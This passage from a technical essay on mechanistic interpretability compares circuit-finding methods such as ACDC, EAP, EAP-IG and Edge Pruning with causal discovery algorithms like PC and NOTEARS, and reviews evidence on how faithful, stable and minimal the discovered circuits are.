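Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the known circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP also needed far less compute, although Syed and colleagues exaggerate when they say that the number of forward passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows no faster than the square of the number of nodes.

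EAP succeeds despite inaccurate estimates. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27) between its estimates and the real effects of patching each edge. The estimates were typically about twice the real effects.

EAP also cannot use KL divergence, ACDC's default score. Before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every derivative is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics instead. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching, which would partly account for curvature in L.

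### Averaging the derivative along a path

Derivatives can also be zero when the score is a task metric. In the toy OR gate from the previous section, EAP gives both edges a score of zero, as HISP does.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with a variant called EAP-IG. The letters stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. EAP-IG blends the original and corrupted prompts in several proportions and averages the derivatives:

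score = (u_corr − u_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂input(v).

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues set m to 5, so the method should take about five times as long as EAP. The method can use KL divergence because the model's predictions on a blended prompt differ from those on the original.

The OR gate shows why the average helps. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). With (1,1) as the original input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, the five blends set both x and y to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative of the output with respect to x is 1 for the first two blends, where x + y is below 1, and 0 for the other three. The average derivative is therefore 0.4 for x, and likewise for y. EAP-IG scores both edges 0.4 and would keep both, whereas ACDC keeps only one.

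Patching either edge alone has no effect on this gate, so 0.4 is a poor estimate of the patching effect, but it is more useful than the true value of zero for finding the circuit. Something similar may happen in real models. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG often produced better circuits than EAP, even though its estimation errors were not consistently smaller.

They tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small and measured circuit faithfulness as

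f = [M(circuit) − M(corrupted)] / [M(model) − M(corrupted)],

where M is the task metric and M(corrupted) is the full model's value on the corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task metric. The gap was widest on two tasks that earlier circuit studies had largely ignored. One was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuits failed completely on this task until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges left and had to be removed, and with 100 or 200 edges nothing remained of the circuit.

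The results were less favourable on IOI. Circuits chosen by patching each edge exactly quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 with logit difference as the score. The experiment did not include ACDC. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each edge independently, even exactly, may be less accurate than ACDC's approach.

### Learning a mask over the edges

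Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, considers all the edges together. It gives each edge a mask g between 0 and 1 and computes the input to a component v as

input(v) = Σ [g(u,v) × output(u) + (1 − g(u,v)) × u_corr].

As in Subnetwork Probing, gradient descent adjusts the masks together, and each one ends up as 0 or 1. The loss combines the KL divergence with a penalty that pushes the number of edges towards a target.

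Edge Pruning thus has nearly the same goal as ACDC, to find a circuit with few edges and a low divergence, but it doesn't search greedily. It can raise an edge's mask again after lowering it if the edge becomes useful once others have weakened, whereas ACDC can't restore an edge it has deleted.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence patterns. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, and each run used one Nvidia H100 GPU:

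| Method | Prompts | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 200 | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| ACDC | 400 | 0.88 | 11.3 hours |
| EAP | 200 | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| EAP | 400 | 3.66 | 43 seconds |
| EAP | 100,000 | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 200 | 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 400 | 0.22 | 49 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 100,000 | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuits did worse than guessing. EAP's circuits did even worse, although EAP had recovered known circuits well in the earlier comparison. On a simpler version of IOI with one sentence pattern, Edge Pruning had a clear advantage only for very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time works well enough when the prompts are this uniform.

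They say they left out Subnetwork Probing because Conmy and colleagues had found it much worse than ACDC. The AUCs in version 2 of the ACDC paper do not clearly support this, and a comparison would have been useful because the two methods are so similar.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The pruning used 32 H100 GPUs. ACDC could have needed 3.9 million evaluations of the same model.

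The move from greedy search to gradient descent has a parallel in causal discovery. In 2018 Xun Zheng and others introduced NOTEARS, which learns a causal graph by adjusting a table of edge weights continuously instead of adding and deleting edges. NOTEARS needs a constraint to prevent cycles, which Edge Pruning doesn't need because it starts from a graph without any. However, Edge Pruning adapts CoFi Pruning, a method for compressing models, and the Edge Pruning paper does not present it as causal discovery.

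### Using one method to narrow the search for another

Syed and colleagues kept ACDC's sequential deletion in a hybrid method that they tried on the docstring task. They first used EAP to discard the least promising edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended the combination for future work. It also takes less computation than ACDC alone. If EAP reduced GPT-2 Small from about 32,000 edges to 1,000, ACDC would need at most 1,000 evaluations. However, ACDC could not restore an edge that EAP had wrongly discarded, such as either input to the OR gate.

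Bhaskar and colleagues also suggested running EAP before Edge Pruning. Philipp Mondorf and others took a similar approach in a 2025 competition (described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), using EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. This is less drastic than discarding edges because gradient descent can still correct a bad starting value. Mondorf's team also averaged the resulting scores with those from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG.

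Another team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, improved how edges are chosen after scoring. They noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so they repeatedly resampled the prompts and kept only the edges whose scores had a consistent sign. This checks for sampling error, which ACDC does not do, but it doesn't test conditional independence.

### How the methods rank now

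Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method must produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so the result does not depend on a single threshold.

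The benchmark averages the circuit faithfulness score f, defined above, over all circuit sizes to get the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. It also averages |1 − f| to get the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better. The measures can disagree because an f of 2 raises CPR but adds as much to CMD as an f of 0. CPR can therefore give high scores to circuits that outperform the model, which Conmy and colleagues wanted to avoid. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the full model does.

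This table gives the CMD for the three combinations of model and task on which the most methods have results. Qwen is the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, and the last two rows come from the 2025 competition:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
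| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Mondorf's average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nikankin's selection method | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Uniform Gradient Sampling is another method that learns a mask over edges. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG did best on average, with several others scoring nearly as well. In the competition, Nikankin's team had especially good CMD scores, apart from a poor 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Mondorf's average had the best CPR on all three combinations in the table. Its CPR was 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2 Small, so its circuits must often have exceeded the full model's logit difference.

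Neither set of results includes ACDC, so its current rank is unknown. The compute required is a likely reason for its absence, since Mueller and colleagues could not run exact patching on the larger models, and ACDC needs a similar number of forward passes. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, but this is weak evidence about ACDC because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching. Exact patching also measures each edge in the full network, whereas ACDC updates the circuit after every deletion.

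Recent papers, such as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), describe circuit-finding algorithms as differing mainly in how they compute each edge's score. EAP-IG is still used as a first step. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find candidate circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things, then tests them by other means.

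### Independence tests on input tokens

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the connection between causal discovery and AI interpretability "an emerging frontier". One of the clearest examples is the method in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023). The method uses conditional independence tests, but the nodes in its graph are the tokens in a single input, not the components of the network.

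An attention head has a matrix A whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. Each row adds up to 1. The head's output is AV, where V contains the tokens' value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues assume that the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The covariance of the outputs is then AAᵀ. They use it to calculate correlations and partial correlations between tokens.

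Suppose, for example, that a text has three tokens and the attention matrix is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The correlations are 0.832 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.585 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.487 between tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.832 × 0.585 = 0.487, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero, and the algorithm deletes their edge even though token 3 gives more weight to token 1 than to token 2. In this interpretation, all of token 1's influence on token 3 passes through token 2.

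Rohekar and colleagues take A from the deepest attention layer. They use Iterative Causal Discovery, which is constraint-based like the PC algorithm but allows for hidden common causes. It outputs a graph that marks which ends of each edge the tests could not determine.

They used these graphs to explain how BERT, an earlier transformer model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. They looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the classification. For reviews of 60 tokens, their method had to remove 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that used the attention weights directly. This suggests that the graphs contain useful information about the predictions, but it does not establish that the edges are real causal links between words.

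The method avoids the problem of deterministic activations by assuming that the tokens form a linear system with normally distributed noise, and it treats the value vectors as that noise. In the network, however, the prompt determines those vectors. Rohekar and colleagues use the central limit theorem to justify treating them as uncorrelated. That theorem explains why sums are often close to normally distributed, but it gives no reason to expect the vectors of two related words to be uncorrelated.

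### A plan to run the PC algorithm on heads and MLPs

*A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, an unsigned page from the Mechanistic Validity project, proposes a closer counterpart to circuit discovery. It would run the PC algorithm on activations from a GPT-style model during the IOI task, with heads and MLPs as nodes, 40 prompts and an α of 0.01. The tests would use partial correlations or a more flexible alternative. The page describes the script as "a stub awaiting implementation", so the experiment has no results.

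The planned settings would make the tests weak. With 40 prompts and an α of 0.01, Fisher's test treats two components as independent if their correlation is below about 0.40 in absolute value. With 20 conditioning variables, the cut-off rises to about 0.55. The algorithm would probably delete many true edges even if the activations satisfied all its assumptions.

The page proposes judging the result by its structural Hamming distance from a reference circuit, which is the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. A distance below five would count as a success. This is a strange target for the PC algorithm because, as explained earlier, an error-free run on data that met its assumptions would recover all the network's edges. The resulting graph could differ from a small circuit by thousands of edges.

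The project also describes a script that applies NOTEARS to the same kind of data, though the page gives no results for it. NOTEARS looks for a table of edge weights W that minimises

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ|W|,

where X contains one row of activations for each of n prompts. The first term measures how well the components predict one another, and the second penalises edges. A further condition, tr(exp(W∘W)) = d, where d is the number of components and W∘W squares each weight, holds only if the graph has no cycles.

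NOTEARS runs no independence tests, so identical columns do not produce the 0/0 that stops a partial correlation test, but they still leave NOTEARS without a unique answer. In the copying chain from the previous section, x and m predict o equally well, so NOTEARS cannot determine which one o reads. The page warns that hidden common causes and violations of causal faithfulness may affect both algorithms, and it recommends checking any graph they produce by patching. It presents ACDC as the interventional alternative.

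### Causal graphs over learned features

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) changed what the nodes represent. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. They learned a directed acyclic graph over these features in GPT-2 Medium with a method modelled on DAGMA, a relative of NOTEARS. Like NOTEARS, it uses continuous optimisation rather than independence tests.

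To check the graphs, they intervened on features the graph picked out and measured the downstream effects relative to those of random interventions. Across three sets of reasoning questions, their method scored 5.65, compared with 2.48 for a ranking that used the features without a graph and 1.03 for a random baseline. The graph therefore helped to find influential features. Some arrows could still be wrong despite a high score, because a feature can have large effects through routes the graph leaves out.

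Using features as nodes does not remove determinism, since a prompt fixes the value of every feature just as it fixes the output of every head. These features may also be the wrong variables. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a known concept inside a model, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) addresses the choice of variables by proving that an existing causal discovery algorithm can identify a causal abstraction from low-level variables. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of certain interventions on a more detailed system. Researchers usually have to propose one and then test whether a network implements it. The proof applies if the graph of the low-level variables has a low-rank structure,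 which roughly means that many variables affect many others through a few shared factors. Whether the result helps with a trained transformer depends on how closely the transformer's graph fits that condition.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper that likened an earlier iterative approach to the PC algorithm, may also draw on causal discovery. It cites work on additive noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

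Transformers have also been built to run causal discovery algorithms. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) built a transformer whose fixed weights carry out such an algorithm on data in its input. Each block performs one update of a continuous method similar in kind to NOTEARS. The ordinary attention models they trained for comparison did not reliably learn the same update, and what the models did learn failed to transfer to larger graphs.

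## Does the comparison give reason to trust the circuits found?

The PC algorithm provably finds the right causal structure, but the proof relies on tests and assumptions that ACDC does not use. ACDC's similarity to the PC algorithm therefore does not show that ACDC finds the mechanism a model really uses. Conmy and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they support ACDC with experiments instead.

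Under causal faithfulness, independence tests show which edges the PC algorithm can safely delete. ACDC runs no such tests, so the proof that PC's deletions are safe does not apply to it. ACDC's deletions can also be wrong. For an OR gate whose inputs are both 1, it deletes an edge that belongs in the circuit, even though the gate has no cycles or hidden causes and the measurements are exact.

The PC theorem also has a clear target, the true causal graph, which doesn't depend on the significance level α. ACDC's target is the part of the network that matters for one behaviour, which depends on how large an effect has to be to count. To prove that ACDC finds the right circuit, someone would first have to define the right circuit without referring to the threshold τ.

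### "Discovery", "recovery" and "ground truth"

According to the abstract of the ACDC paper, the algorithm "rediscovered" all five types of component in the Greater-Than circuit, and the paper often describes ACDC as recovering circuits. These words suggest that each circuit already existed, with definite boundaries. In causal discovery, a theorem justifies such language, at least when its assumptions hold, but in the ACDC paper the words mean that ACDC's output agrees with an earlier study.

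Conmy and colleagues use the term "ground truth" in the docstring task for the 37-edge circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested but could not test. That circuit favours wrong names on average, so it is a poor ground truth for the behaviour.

The ACDC paper acknowledges these problems. It sometimes puts "ground-truth" in quotation marks, and it warns that the people who found the reference circuits often reported gaps in their own understanding. It also says that ACDC "is not robust" and fails at some settings. An appendix describes ACDC as a research tool that is not mature enough for uses where society depends on knowing exactly what a model does.

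Shorter descriptions of ACDC tend to omit these caveats. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it as a tool for "systematically identifying internal circuits". Its search is systematic but can still return the wrong edges.

### The evidence offered instead of a theorem

The main evidence in the ACDC paper is that ACDC's circuits agree with circuits that researchers found by hand. Those researchers also used patching, and ACDC automates their procedure. The agreement therefore shows that the automation works, but if patching led to errors in the circuits found by hand, it could lead to the same errors in ACDC's circuits.

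The tracr networks avoid this problem, since researchers know their circuits for certain. But ACDC got its perfect scores on them using zero ablation. With corrupted inputs, which Conmy and colleagues prefer for language models, its AUC was only 0.679 on the proportion task and 0.200, well below chance, on the reversal task.

The reset-network test described earlier checks whether a method reports circuits that aren't there. There is some reason for concern, because Vivek Ramanujan and others found in 2020 that networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform well. Conmy and colleagues shuffled each layer's query, key and value matrices and any MLP biases. This preserves features such as the average size of the activations. They then used each method to search the scrambled network for a part whose predictions matched those of the original trained network.

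The ACDC paper calls Subnetwork Probing and HISP "somewhat more prone" than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Atkinson and Prakash go further and say that the other two methods seem to find such circuits while ACDC does not. Either way, the test can't show whether a circuit is complete, because a method that returned an empty circuit for every network would pass.

A third kind of evidence comes from checking a circuit with another method. In the experiment on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", ACDC's circuit suggested that two heads in the middle layers read the name and two later heads read from the word "is". Chris Mathwin and others then ran GPT-2 Small without patching and confirmed that these heads attended to those words. This evidence did not depend on ACDC's threshold.

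Using ACDC in this way doesn't require a guarantee that its output is right. It also fits Atkinson's view that ACDC's reputation comes less from its algorithm than from the idea of automating the search and checking the results against known circuits. He thinks this idea has "held up reasonably well", but that depends on the quality of the known circuits.

### Testing the known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits that researchers use to evaluate methods such as ACDC. They designed three strict tests:

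- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task once the circuit is corrupted. Its scores across prompts should then be statistically independent of the full model's.
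- **Minimality.** Removing any edge in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To obtain useless edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracr, proportion | pass | pass | pass |
| tracr, reversal | pass | pass | pass |
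| Repeated patterns (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The tracr circuits are correct by construction, so their results suggest that the tests work as intended. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test.

Even a pass is limited evidence that a circuit is correct. A circuit passes when the test fails to detect a fault, much as the PC algorithm deletes an edge when a test fails to detect dependence. Too little data makes both outcomes more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real faults. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass.

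The minimality results matter most for interpreting ACDC's scores. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit noticeably less faithful. A method that correctly left out half of the 262 reference edges for Greater-Than would have a true positive rate of only 50%. ACDC's 26% on that task may therefore be better than it looks, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether ACDC left out the right edges.

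Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compared each circuit with 100 random ones built from paths between the embeddings and the output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, even though they have only about 3% and 1% of the edges themselves. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of their models' edges. So the known circuits are much better than chance, although most of them don't meet the strict standards.

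Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less informative. On IOI and Greater-Than, corrupting the circuit alone did more damage than corrupting the whole model. Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted inputs.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network had only 18 connections, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data when run alone.

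They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. A neuron might act as an AND gate in one interpretation and an OR gate in another, as long as its activations were consistent with each. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, which gave more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits after searching only its last few layers.

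These counts probably overstate the problem for ACDC. A circuit counted as perfect if its answers matched the model's, whereas ACDC's KL divergence could distinguish between circuits that give the same answers with different confidence. Some of the circuits may also contain others, which is a milder disagreement than using entirely different routes. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in language models too, repeated ACDC runs on similar prompts could return different edges. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the possibility of several distinct circuits for one behaviour as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

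With both methods, more than one answer can fit the evidence. The PC algorithm returns the whole class of graphs that fit the independences, but ACDC returns a single circuit without indicating that there are alternatives. For an OR gate, for example, it reports only one input, even though the other would have done equally well.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any circuit that allows it. Someone who wants to know how the model computes its answer has to choose among them. They could choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

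### What patching does establish

ACDC's evidence can still be described as causal despite these problems, because patching is a real intervention on a system whose components and connections are all known. Atticus Geiger and others had already used such interventions to test whether a network implements a simpler causal model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain the effect of a patch using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In medicine, researchers need assumptions to estimate such an effect because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. In a network, they can calculate it exactly for any one prompt and corrupted input. ACDC measures effects just as directly, but in a partly corrupted network.

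The uncertainty arises when researchers average each edge's effects over a sample of prompts and apply a cut-off to get a circuit for the whole task. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each IOI prompt and found that it varied widely between prompts. An edge could matter a great deal on a few prompts and still have a small average effect. Using more prompts would make the average more precise but would not remove this variation.

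To see how this affects circuits, they studied IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They created 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, and they ran the full search on each one. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index,

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit.

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Méloux and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts, the corrupted inputs and the search settings. They report that circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes and recommend that researchers routinely publish stability measures.

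Their experiments covered EAP and its relatives, so they are only indirect evidence about ACDC. But ACDC also uses averages to decide whether to keep or delete each edge, and an edge whose effect is close to τ could be kept with one set of prompts and deleted with another. Since each deletion affects later tests, changing one decision could change later ones.

### Proofs about greedy deletion

Researchers have begun to prove what circuit searches can and cannot achieve. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery in 2024. Méloux and colleagues, who worked on small networks, cite the difficulty of these problems as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

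A circuit might match the model on the tested inputs but fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this by joining a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other for every input in a continuous range. A similar method covers a range of replacement values for patching. In their experiments, which used vision models, they report that even tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by ordinary sampling stop matching the model.

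They also prove results about the size of circuits, and these come closer to a counterpart of the PC theorem. The proofs start with a fixed condition that decides whether a circuit is faithful. An example adapted from theirs has two inputs, x and y, and six components:

A = y, B = x, C = x, D = x XOR y, E = x XOR y, F = 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. The repeated terms cancel, so its output is always y, and a circuit is faithful if its output is always y too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal:

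| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | A |

Testing one component at a time can be misleading. For example, in a circuit with components A, B and C, removing B or C alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves A, which is faithful.

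A single greedy pass is guaranteed only to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point in the search. This guarantee is weak, because a quasi-minimal circuit needs only one essential edge and can contain thousands of useless ones. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit. On a graph with 32,000 edges, one pass takes 32,000 checks, and repeated passes could take about 500 million in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues credit Adolfi and others with a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in roughly 15 checks on a graph of this size.

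These results do not directly cover ACDC. Hadad and colleagues cite the ACDC paper for a condition that keeps the KL divergence below a threshold, but ACDC's τ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total. In the earlier six-edge example, ACDC deleted the edge from the embeddings to the MLP because the divergence rose by only 0.04. That deletion brought the total to 0.07, so a fixed limit of 0.05 would have prevented it. A version of ACDC with such a limit would have the guarantee for a single greedy pass.

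A stronger guarantee is possible if adding edges to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property called monotonicity. Any edge the search keeps would then remain necessary after later deletions, so one pass would produce a subset-minimal circuit. Monotonicity would play a role similar to that of causal faithfulness in the PC theorem, because it would justify decisions the search never revisits.

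The six-component network lacks this property, because A alone is faithful but A and B together are not. The IOI circuit doesn't appear to have it either. As Shi and colleagues removed more of its edges, its faithfulness sometimes worsened and sometimes improved. They attribute this to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers.
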